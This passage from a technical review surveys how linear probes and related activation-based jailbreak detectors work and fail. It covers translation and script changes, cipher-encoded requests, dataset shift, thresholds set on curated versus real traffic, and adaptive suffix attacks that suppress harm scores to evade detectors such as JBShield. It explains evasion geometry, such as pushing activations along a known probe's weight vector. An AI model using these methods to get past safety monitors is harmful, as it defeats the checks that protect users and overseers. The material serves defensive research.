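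Ifebi and colleagues found less alignment between languages than Wang and colleagues, who found parallel directions, but this may reflect their different methods. The smallest angle between the English harmfulness subspace and that of another language was between 40° and 65° in the highest tier and between 85° and 90° in the lowest. Ifebi and colleagues built these subspaces from the weights of their probes, whereas Wang and colleagues compared differences in means. With a few hundred prompts and thousands of dimensions, many sets of weights can separate the same training data, so two probes can point in quite different directions even when harmful and harmless prompts differ in the same way in both languages.

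*Minionese* treats refusal as a threshold on the projection and concludes that the refusal mechanism stays intact in low-resource languages but receives too weak a signal. This is plausible for the third tier, where probes still work, but the researchers did not test it by changing activations, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. If a stronger harm signal produced a stronger refusal signal, as this explanation implies, the two should also rise together across languages. They did in Qwen (correlation 0.53), but the correlations were negative in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79).

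The study also tested prompts written in a different script and prompts that mixed two languages. Changing the script raised compliance sharply for some languages, reaching 99% for Korean in Llama, but almost never worked for languages that already use the Latin script. Mixing languages worked to some degree in every tier. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that a change of script destroys the harm signal early and that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language. They present probe and angle measurements only for plain translation, so both suggestions rest mainly on compliance rates. Mixed prompts would also be a problem for a developer who set a separate threshold for each language, since no single threshold would clearly apply.

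### Text the model must decode

A direction can detect harm in encoded text only if the model has decoded the text's meaning. If the model can't decode a cipher, a detector that uses the model's activations will miss the harm, but the model can't follow the request either. The dangerous case is a request that the model decodes well enough to answer but the detector still misses.

Two studies found that probes work much better on encoded text once the model can read the cipher. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes for requests related to biological harm had an AUROC between about 0.57 and 0.67 on text in five ciphers. After the researchers trained the model to read each cipher, using ordinary conversations and examples of decoding, the AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 without retraining the probes. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues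 (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary text performed no better than chance on encoded text that a model could not decode, and almost perfectly once it could.

A third study got a less encouraging result with probes trained on plain text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) considers services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. A customer could use such a service to teach the model a cipher and then make harmful requests in it. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B on several ciphers and on harmless tasks, then trained one linear probe on activations from all the copies.

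A probe trained only on plain text detected few of the harmful requests in unfamiliar ciphers, even though these models had learned to read them. Adding one family of ciphers to the probe's training data greatly improved detection. When trained on more ciphers, the probe caught 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful requests in three ciphers absent from its training data, and it rarely flagged ordinary requests to the harmlessly fine-tuned copies.

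The shifted-language example suggests how the poor result for plain-text training could be consistent with the other two studies. Youstra and colleagues measured this effect as accuracy at a threshold, while the other studies reported AUROC. If encoding lowers every prompt's score, a probe can rank the prompts correctly and still miss most of the harmful ones at its original threshold. None of the three studies reports the average scores needed to check this.

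The high detection rates don't show that the probe recognizes harm, because every encoded request in the test was harmful. The researchers chose not to define harmless uses of a model that someone had fine-tuned on a harmful cipher. A probe that flagged all encoded text would have caught every attack in the test with no false alarms. Flagging all encoded text might be acceptable to a company that sees no legitimate use for it.

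The same problem affects another of the study's findings. The researchers fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 directions predicted harm almost perfectly, and performance stayed above chance until about the 300th. They conclude that harm occupies a subspace with many dimensions. But encoded and plain text differ in many ways, and some of these directions may only distinguish one from the other.

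*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing plain encoded prompts, with no fine-tuning to teach the model the cipher. Its classifier uses a model's internal representations from layers where they are similar across languages and across text, images and audio. Average accuracy was 86.22% in 53 natural languages and 73.06% in 20 cipher languages. The lower accuracy on ciphers fits the idea that detection depends on the model understanding the text, but the average may combine ciphers that the model decodes easily with others that it can't decode at all. To test this idea, researchers would need to compare detection accuracy on each cipher with the model's ability to decode it.

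The evidence on encoded text is thin. Three of the four studies used models fine-tuned to read a cipher, and all four used trained classifiers. No published study appears to have projected encoded prompts onto the refusal or harmfulness direction of an unmodified chat model, with a threshold fixed on plain text. Detection can fail even when a model can read the request, since code-framed requests also lost their harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt.

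This gap will matter more as models improve. Youstra and colleagues found that the difference between a model's performance on plain and encoded text shrinks as models grow, so larger models may need less help to understand a cipher. A reasoning model might also decode a request step by step before it answers. The harmful content would then first appear in the model's activations during reasoning, after a detector that reads only the prompt has scored the request.

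## Linear probes on unseen datasets and published attacks

Changing a harmful prompt's language can lower its score below a fixed threshold. Harmful prompts from a different dataset can also score below the threshold, even when they are undisguised and in plain English. This complicates every jailbreak test, because a probe that misses ordinary harmful requests from an unfamiliar source may miss an attack for reasons unrelated to the attack.

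### Plain harmful requests from another dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. (This is not the Wang team that compared refusal directions in fourteen languages.) Each probe used the final-layer activation at the last token to distinguish one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. On new prompts from the same two sets, the probes were more than 98% accurate.

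The researchers then trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench. Every prompt in those two test sets is harmful, so the accuracy is also the detection rate:

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench prompts detected | AdvBench prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
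| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Larger models did no better. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two probes detected 13.0% and 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts.

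Random guessing would have caught about half, so a rate near zero means the probe had learned a feature that predicted the wrong label on the new data. The form of the prompts is a likely candidate. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly instructions, so a probe could do well in training by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of those versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Alarming words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of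 the safe prompts in XSTest.

A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data. The training task therefore hardly required a language model, and a probe could have succeeded by using an easier clue than harm.

It is hard to tell from this control how much of the improvement came from the phrasing alone. The researchers told GPT-4o to prefer replacements that resembled the original words, which made some of the text awkward, and the rewording probably removed that awkwardness along with the phrasing. But awkward wording doesn't make a prompt more harmful, so the false alarms are errors by the probes whether the phrasing or the awkwardness caused them.

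### A badly trained probe or a missing representation

Three of the models could recognize the harm when the researchers asked them directly whether prompts were safe. They answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model and dataset. This is evidence against the possibility that the probes failed because the models have no stable representation of harm, and Wang and colleagues themselves blame the probes. But answering that question may involve computations that don't occur when a model simply responds to a request, so the result doesn't prove that the information was there for the probes to find.

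A toy example shows how a probe can fail in both ways even when harm is perfectly represented. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks harm and the second tracks whether the prompt is a question. The harmful training prompts are all questions and average (1, 3). The harmless ones are all instructions and average (−1, −3). The difference in means is (2, 6), so the probe scores a prompt by adding its first number to three times its second, with a threshold of 0:

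| Prompt | Activation | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question (in training) | (1, 3) | 10 | Harmful |
| Harmless instruction (in training) | (−1, −3) | −10 | Harmless |
| Harmful instruction (new) | (1, −3) | −8 | Harmless |
| Harmless question (new) | (−1, 3) | 8 | Harmful |

The probe misses the new harmful prompt and flags the new harmless one, although a probe using only the first number would have classified all four correctly. If all four kinds had been equally common in the training data, the difference in means would have been (2, 0) and the probe would have made no errors.

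Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, made this kind of correction on a related task, detecting instructions that an attacker has hidden in the web pages, emails or other material that an AI agent reads. Standard probes in six open models flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no hidden instructions. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data, with no other changes, reduced these false alarms to between 4% and 27%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. False alarms also stayed low in applications absent from the training data, but detection there depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

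Better training data also help probes detect harmful requests, but probes still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts, merged two of them, and trained probes with one dataset left out at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes detected 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when those datasets were left out of training. The earlier study's corresponding probes in the same model detected at most 41.7% and 29.0%. Overall, AUROC still fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on unseen ones.

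Part of the remaining problem is that information about harm overlaps with information about a prompt's source. A second classifier identified the source dataset of 89.1% of prompts from the same activations. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Unlike the two numbers in the toy example, the corresponding signals in a real model apparently are not independent.

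Detection of HarmBench prompts rose from about 43% to 65% when Fomin took activations from the last template token instead of the last token of the user's message. Activations at the template token reflect whether the model is about to refuse, which helps detect plain harmful requests but is less likely to help with successful jailbreaks.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured how much information probes provide beyond the wording of a prompt. He trained probes in four base models on XSTest, which includes safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. On types of prompt absent from the training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from OR-Bench, another test set, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's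 to 0.640. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They detected more than vocabulary but still responded partly to the appearance of harm.

Two other results suggest that a probe can work well outside its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that linear probes for harmful intent performed almost perfectly even on new jailbreaks. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of many kinds of harm and used the highest of their scores. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this combination was accurate on 100 HarmBench prompts. It was much less accurate in Qwen2 7B, where it tended to classify harmful prompts as safe.

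The near-zero detection rates are therefore better evidence about narrow training data than about the models. They also show that 98% accuracy on test prompts from the training datasets is weak evidence that a probe will work on other prompts.

### Twelve families of published attacks

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested a linear probe and three more elaborate detectors on published jailbreaks. It used four chat models from 2023 and 2024, which are old by current standards. The twelve attack families included optimized suffixes, translation into Zulu, jailbreak templates, persuasion, and rewriting by another language model. All the attacks were static, so none was adapted to the detectors.

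The researchers trained the probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless plain prompts and chose its layer by testing on held-out parts of that data. The harmless prompts included 200 that sound harmful, which should have made the probe less likely to rely on alarming words. The training data contained no jailbreaks from the test, so the experiment measures how well a direction learned from plain requests works on disguised ones. They set the thresholds using about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

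SAA, one of the two suffix families, combines a fixed template with an optimized suffix. The last column gives its results for a perplexity check, which flags text that a language model finds improbable:

| Model | Probe: mean AUROC | Probe: mean detection at 1% false positives | Probe: mean detection at 5% | Probe: SAA detected at 5% | Perplexity: SAA detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 0.2% | 100% |
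| Llama-3 8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% | 46.6% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 25.2% |

A probe with a mean AUROC of 0.950 caught, on average, only slightly more than a third of attacks when the threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate on harmless prompts. The means give each family equal weight, although some families have 500 prompts and one has only 19.

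The linear probe compared well with the three more elaborate detectors:

- MTK, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, ranks a prompt's nearest harmless reference prompts among harmful ones at each layer and flags a sequence of ranks that would be unusual for a harmless prompt.
- *HiddenDetect*, by Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), converts the last token's activations into scores for each word in the vocabulary and compares them with a list of refusal words, so it doesn't use the difference-in-means refusal direction.
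- *GradSafe*, by Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make the reply "Sure" more likely, and compares the result with the average for two known harmful prompts.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the linear probe had the highest mean detection rate of the four in every model except Vicuna, where MTK reached 36.9%. At 5%, MTK did best in every model except Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues caution against treating these results as a ranking, because they had to adapt some of the detectors to new models. The comparison does suggest that the low detection rates are not due only to using a linear method.

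The probe failed on SAA for different reasons in different models. In Llama-3, its AUROC was only 0.586, so it had lost most of its ability to rank the attacks above harmless prompts. In Llama-2 and Vicuna, the AUROC was about 0.88, and a typical SAA prompt scored higher than most harmless prompts. But almost no SAA prompts exceeded the threshold, which was set so that 5% of harmless prompts scored above it. Lowering the threshold could in principle catch the attacks in Llama-2 and Vicuna, with more false positives, but would help little in Llama-3.

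The SAA results probably look more all-or-nothing than they would for a varied set of attacks. The 500 prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so their scores bunch together and a small change in the threshold can move nearly all of them from missed to detected. With MTK on Llama-2, for example, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

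The perplexity check caught every SAA prompt in three of the models, even at a 1% false-positive rate. Across all twelve families, it detected an average of only 8.5% to 17.1% of attacks at that rate, because many jailbreaks are fluent text. A developer could therefore run it alongside a probe, but not instead of one.

Zulu prompts also often showed a gap between AUROC and detection rate. Half of the 16 combinations of model and internal detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on these prompts but detected fewer than 20% of them at the 5% threshold. Prompts in other low-resource languages have shown a similar pattern.

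### Removing the suffix and adding examples

The SAA prompts contain both a template and a suffix, and either could be responsible for the missed detections. To separate them, and to test a wider range of requests, Tehabsim and colleagues combined the template and suffixes with 850 different harmful requests. They then removed the suffixes and tested the prompts again. They ran this experiment with MTK, not the linear probe, at the 5% threshold:

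| Model | Detected by MTK with the suffix | Detected by MTK without the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.8% | 6.7% |

The suffix caused nearly all the missed attacks in the two Llama models, but in Vicuna the template alone was enough to hide most of them. The researchers reused existing suffixes without optimizing them for the new requests, so some of the prompts may not have worked as jailbreaks. The results measure how well the detector caught attack prompts, not how much harm it would have prevented.

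Successful suffixes tend to suppress the refusal direction. They seem to have a similar effect on MTK scores, although MTK doesn't measure a single direction. In the two Llama models and Vicuna, fewer harmful reference prompts ranked ahead of the nearest harmless ones for an SAA prompt than for a typical harmless prompt. The same suffixes might also cause the linear probe to miss attacks, but the study doesn't report that test.

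A developer who knows about an attack could add examples of it to the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time to allow 5% false positives:

| Model | SAA detected: control | SAA detected: SAA examples | Other eleven families detected: control | Other eleven families detected: SAA examples |
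|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The SAA examples worked well in Llama-2 and worked with modest drawbacks in Llama-3 and Vicuna. In Mistral, they didn't improve detection of SAA, and detection of the other attack families fell sharply. Changing the reference prompts changes the scores of both harmless prompts and attacks, so the threshold also moves, and attacks that had scored just above it can fall below it.

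A linear probe might have the same problem because it has only one set of weights for every kind of attack. Adding examples of one family could shift its direction away from the one that best detects another. The experiment did not test this. It also replaced existing examples instead of enlarging the set, so a larger and more varied set might avoid some of the losses.

When the researchers redrew only MTK's reference prompts, its detection of SAA in Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Average AUROC varied relatively little across full reruns of MTK with different random seeds, so reporting only the average could hide this instability.

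### Thresholds on real traffic

The detection rates for the linear probe above use thresholds set on real conversations. Researchers often set thresholds on curated prompts instead, such as those in Dolly, a collection of instructions and questions written for training chat models. Tehabsim and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 5% of 200 Dolly prompts and then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and from WildChat, another collection of real conversations:

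| Model | False positives on ToxicChat | False positives on WildChat | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe detected 95.4% of attacks in Llama-2 with 5% false positives on Dolly, but it flagged two to five times as many real prompts as intended, so those figures would be badly misleading for a deployed chatbot. Adjusting the threshold to allow only about 5% false positives on real traffic reduced detection by 20 to 36 percentage points.

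One reason is that Dolly also supplied some of the probe's harmless training examples, so Dolly prompts tend to score low and a threshold set on them is too low for other text. Sampling error can't explain the whole gap, because with only 200 prompts it could plausibly have raised the real rate from 5% to about 9%, and every rate in the table is higher. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, but still imperfectly.

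Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar problem in Vicuna 7B with a stricter threshold. They set a middle-layer probe to block 1% of 805 general instructions. Of 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones, 26 then went unanswered, compared with 8 without the probe. Their early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, another sign that probes can learn where text comes from.

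Setting a threshold on curated harmful prompts can instead make a detector miss other harmful prompts. Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench because those scored lower. A developer therefore needs recent, representative traffic to control false alarms, but even that doesn't show how many attacks of a new kind the detector will catch.

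### When attacks are rare

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms if nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts and a thousand attacks. The table applies the Llama-3 probe's results, the best of the four at a 1% false-positive rate, and assumes that the attacks are spread evenly over the twelve families:

| Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks |
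|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives | 10,000 | 416 | 584 | 4.0% |
| 5% false positives | 50,000 | 683 | 317 | 1.3% |
| Set on Dolly (12.4% on ToxicChat) | 124,000 | 880 | 120 | 0.7% |

At the strictest threshold, 24 of every 25 flagged prompts are harmless. Lowering the threshold to allow 5% false positives catches 267 more attacks but adds 40,000 false alarms, or about 150 for each extra attack. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 attacks would produce ten false alarms for each one if its false positive rate were 1%. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic, a tenth of that rate. At 0.1%, the example would have 1,000 false alarms, so a detector that caught every attack would be right about half the prompts it flagged. Tehabsim and colleagues don't report how much the linear probe detects at 0.1%, and their test set of 500 harmless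 prompts is too small to measure such a low rate reliably.

How much the false positives matter depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. Blocking 10,000 harmless prompts to stop 416 attacks would annoy many users. Sending all 10,416 flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check is easier to justify, since that check would handle only about 1% of the traffic. But the 584 attacks that the probe missed would not reach it.

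The assumption that attacks are spread evenly also favors the detector, because people who want harmful answers can choose whichever published jailbreak works. If all 1,000 attacks used SAA, the Llama-3 probe would catch none of them at either the 1% or the 5% threshold, and every prompt it flagged would be a false alarm.

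## Attacks optimized against the directions themselves

Tehabsim and colleagues tested only static attacks. An attacker who knows how a detector works can instead search for an input that gets a harmful answer and also scores as benign. These adaptive attacks are a harder test, and they are important for open models because anyone can compute those models' internal directions.

### Why a known linear detector is exposed

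A linear detector computes a score w · h + b for an activation h and flags the prompt if the score is positive. The vector w holds the weights, and b sets the threshold. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary. If ‖w‖ is the length of w, the distance from h to this boundary is:

distance = |w · h + b| / ‖w‖

Adding a vector δ to h changes the score by w · δ. The size of this change is at most ‖w‖ times the length of δ, and it reaches that limit only when δ is parallel to w. The shortest way across the boundary is therefore along w. *DeepFool* (2015) used this result to find the smallest changes that fool a classifier, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states it as a lemma.

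In the toy model, w is (4, 0) and b is −4, which puts the boundary halfway between the two groups. The average harmful prompt, at (3, 1), has a score of 8, so it is 8/4, or 2, from the boundary. The shortest path to the boundary ends at (1, 1).

Knowing w helps an attacker a lot when activations have many dimensions. Llama-3 8B's activations have 4,096, so a push in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 (1/√4,096) of its length along w. To cross the boundary, a random push would have to be about 64 times as long as a push along w, and it would probably disrupt the model's text before it got there.

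The attacker also has to control only one coordinate to evade the detector, the projection onto w. The other 4,095 can still carry the information the model uses to produce a harmful answer, as the second coordinate does for the attacked prompt at (0.5, 4). Training the detector on better data changes which coordinate the attacker has to control, but not how many. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that similar attacks can evade many kinds of detectors that read raw activations, including probes and outlier detectors.

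### From activations to real prompts

An attacker who can edit activations can take the shortest path across the boundary. With only prompts, the attacker has to find real tokens that move the activation across it while still getting a harmful answer from the model.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that adding a steering vector to a model's activations almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. Even a vector chosen to match some prompt's activation at one token will almost surely stop matching at the next. This is because the set of prompts is countable while activations vary continuously, so prompts can't reach most points in activation space.

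The proof does little to protect a detector, because it rules out only exact matches. An attacker only has to find a prompt that scores below the threshold, not reproduce a particular activation. The proof would still hold even if the reachable points were packed very closely together.

Token order places a more useful limit on these attacks. A suffix cannot change activations at the tokens before it, so it can hide a request only from a detector that also reads later tokens. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this with a detector that scores every token for harm and averages the scores. The detector flagged every harmful prompt before a suffix optimized against it was added. With the suffix, it flagged none, and the median score fell from 7.8 to −7.7.

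A second version of the detector gave more weight to tokens with higher harm scores. It still flagged every attacked prompt at the same false-positive rate, even when the attack targeted it, and its median score barely changed (45.7 before and 46.0 after). To see why, suppose eight request tokens each score 6 and an attacker adds sixteen that each score −9. The average falls from 6 to −4, but the highest score is still 6.

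This protection applies only to text added after the request, not to role-play or rewriting. The experiment was also easier for the attacker than most. Without the defence, 95% of attacks succeeded, so the suffix had to evade the detector but faced little resistance from the model.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested an adversarial suffix against a probe at one layer of Qwen3-4B, trained to recognize instructions that an attacker had hidden in other text. The suffix had to lower the probe's score while the model still followed the hidden instructions. It reduced detection from 100% to 47.5% at a 5% false-positive rate. A separate classifier that reads only the text detected 62.5% of the attacks without the suffix and 60% with it. The suffix therefore exploited the probe's particular weights and did not make the attack harder to detect in general. The study did not test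 whether an attacker who knew about both detectors could evade both.

### JBShield under a stronger attack

The most detailed adaptive test concerns JBShield, a detector that *JBShield* (2025) introduced. It reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and computes two scores, one for harm and one for signs of a jailbreak:

harm score = cos(h − average harmless activation, harm direction)

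jailbreak score = cos(h − average harmful activation, jailbreak direction)

The harm direction captures the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the jailbreak direction captures the main difference between jailbreak prompts of one kind and plain harmful prompts. JBShield computes a score for each direction and flags a prompt only if both scores reach their respective thresholds. The scores can come from different layers. Because they are cosine similarities, their boundaries are cones and the distance formula doesn't apply exactly, but each score still depends on one fixed direction that an attacker can compute.

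The original paper reported that none of its adaptive attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B, including one that tried to lower the harm score and raise the jailbreak score. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that the paper doesn't describe that attack in detail and that its code isn't available. They built their own attacks on the same model, assuming the attacker has full access to the model and the detector.

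They used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and searched for a separate suffix for each. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and JBShield did not flag the prompt. The rates are shares of the suffixes found, because some searches failed:

| What the suffixes targeted | Suffixes found | Flagged for harm | Flagged for jailbreak | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
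| Refusal direction only | 98 | 92.8% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Jailbreak score only | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both scores equally | 98 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 14.2% |
| Harm score only | 94 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Refusal direction and harm score | 88 | 0% | 100% | 53.4% |

When the attack suppressed only the refusal direction, JBShield still detected harm in nearly all the prompts. Once the attack also targeted the harm score, harm detections fell to zero and more than half of the suffixes succeeded.

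Derya and Sunar's results support their conclusion that an attack on JBShield needs to target the detector, but not that it also needs to target refusal. Targeting the harm score alone succeeded with 50.0% of 94 suffixes, and targeting the refusal direction as well succeeded with 53.4% of 88. Both come to 47 of the original 100 requests. The combined attack's reported rate was higher only because the search found fewer suffixes.

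The attack on the harm score alone was not designed to stop the model from refusing, yet half of its suffixes produced harmful answers. Lowering the harm score must often have weakened refusal as well, which suggests that the score partly measures refusal. This is plausible because JBShield reads activations at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that they reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

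But suffixes aimed at the refusal direction left most harm scores above the threshold. The difference between token positions that Zhao and colleagues studied doesn't explain this, because both directions come from comparing harmful and harmless prompts at the last token. JBShield may use a different layer, or the attack may have lowered the harm scores without pushing them below the threshold.

JBShield also has a second component, which changes the model's activations instead of blocking the prompt. It adds the harm direction when it detects harm and, independently, subtracts the jailbreak direction when it detects a jailbreak. With this component, the combined attack's success rate fell from 53.4% (47 requests) to 30.7% (27 requests). The jailbreak score was still high for every suffix, so this component could act on that score even when the detector's rule did not flag the prompt.

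Giving JBShield more calibration examples did not help. Derya and Sunar repeated the attack after recalibrating it with between 10 and 50 prompts of each kind. The success rate varied between 43.6% and 64.1% with no clear trend, and the harm score never flagged a suffix. In the original paper, an attack with a similar aim had a success rate of zero against the same detector, compared with about 50% here, so an adaptive attack may fail because it is weak even when the defence is vulnerable.

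### Rules that require two signals

Requiring both signals to fire before flagging a prompt reduces false alarms. If each signal wrongly fires on 5% of benign prompts, and the errors are independent, both fire on 0.25%. But an attacker then has to suppress only one signal and can choose the easier one. Flagging a prompt when either signal fires would force the attacker to suppress both, but it would raise the false-positive rate to 9.75%.

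In the JBShield experiments, suffixes optimized to evade the jailbreak score did so easily, but none of them produced a harmful answer. The harm score was more vulnerable. When the suffixes targeted both scores equally, 72.4% of the prompts that JBShield missed set off the harm signal and 27.5% set off the jailbreak signal. JBShield would have caught any prompt that set off both, and the two shares add up to almost 100%, so nearly every missed prompt set off exactly one.

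A rule that flagged prompts on either signal would therefore have caught nearly all these suffixes. Derya and Sunar also found that lowering one score tended to raise the other, which suggests such a rule would be harder to evade. But their searches stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged the prompt, so they did not show how hard it would be to suppress both scores. They also did not report how many harmless prompts the rule would flag.

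*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector that requires two signals, this one for hidden instructions. One linear probe predicts whether the text contains such an instruction, and another predicts whether the model will follow it. Both use measurements of how the model divides its attention between the developer's instructions and outside text. The detector blocks a prompt only when both probes fire, so the model can still do its normal task when it would have ignored the hidden instruction.

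This rule has a better justification than reducing false alarms, since an attack the model ignores does no harm. But it has the same weakness, because an attacker can get past it by fooling only one probe.

### Comparing scores across layers and tokens

Derya and Sunar also designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) as a replacement for JBShield. RTV computes the cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction at each of the last five tokens in three layers, which gives 15 scores per prompt. It then checks whether the pattern of scores looks like that of ordinary harmless prompts or ordinary harmful prompts.

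To do this, it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each score normally varies and which scores tend to rise and fall together. If f is the list of scores for a prompt, μ is the average list for one group, and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within that group, the distance is:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Suppose there are only two scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt with both scores 0.1 above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0 from the group. A prompt with one score 0.1 above average and the other 0.1 below has a distance of about 4.5, because that combination is rare even though each score is normal by itself.

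RTV flags a prompt only if it is far from both groups, so it detects unusual prompts and needs no examples of jailbreaks. An ordinary harmful request passes, and the model itself has to refuse it.

On 164 prompts from the successful attack on JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 and detected all of them at a 5% false-positive rate and 81% at 1%. The attack had moved the refusal scores into a range between those of harmful and harmless prompts, where few ordinary prompts lie. But the attack was designed to evade JBShield, so this was a static test for RTV. The ordinary test prompts came from the same two datasets as the calibration prompts, so false positives could be much more common on real traffic, as they were when Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on Dolly.

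Derya and Sunar credit RTV's performance to its use of several layers, but their own comparisons show only a small benefit:

| Scores used | AUROC | Attack prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, five tokens | 0.995 | 100% |
| Layer 18 only, five tokens | 0.992 | 97.6% |
| Three layers, last token only | 0.976 | 92.7% |

Using several tokens helped more than using several layers. More layers might make a larger difference against an attacker who targets RTV, but the paper doesn't report an adaptive attack on the single-layer version.

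Evidence conflicts on whether attacks work better when they target one layer or many. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) state in the abstract of *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* that suppressing refusal across all layers and token positions works better than targeting one layer and position. A nearly identical abstract, for *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, states the opposite.

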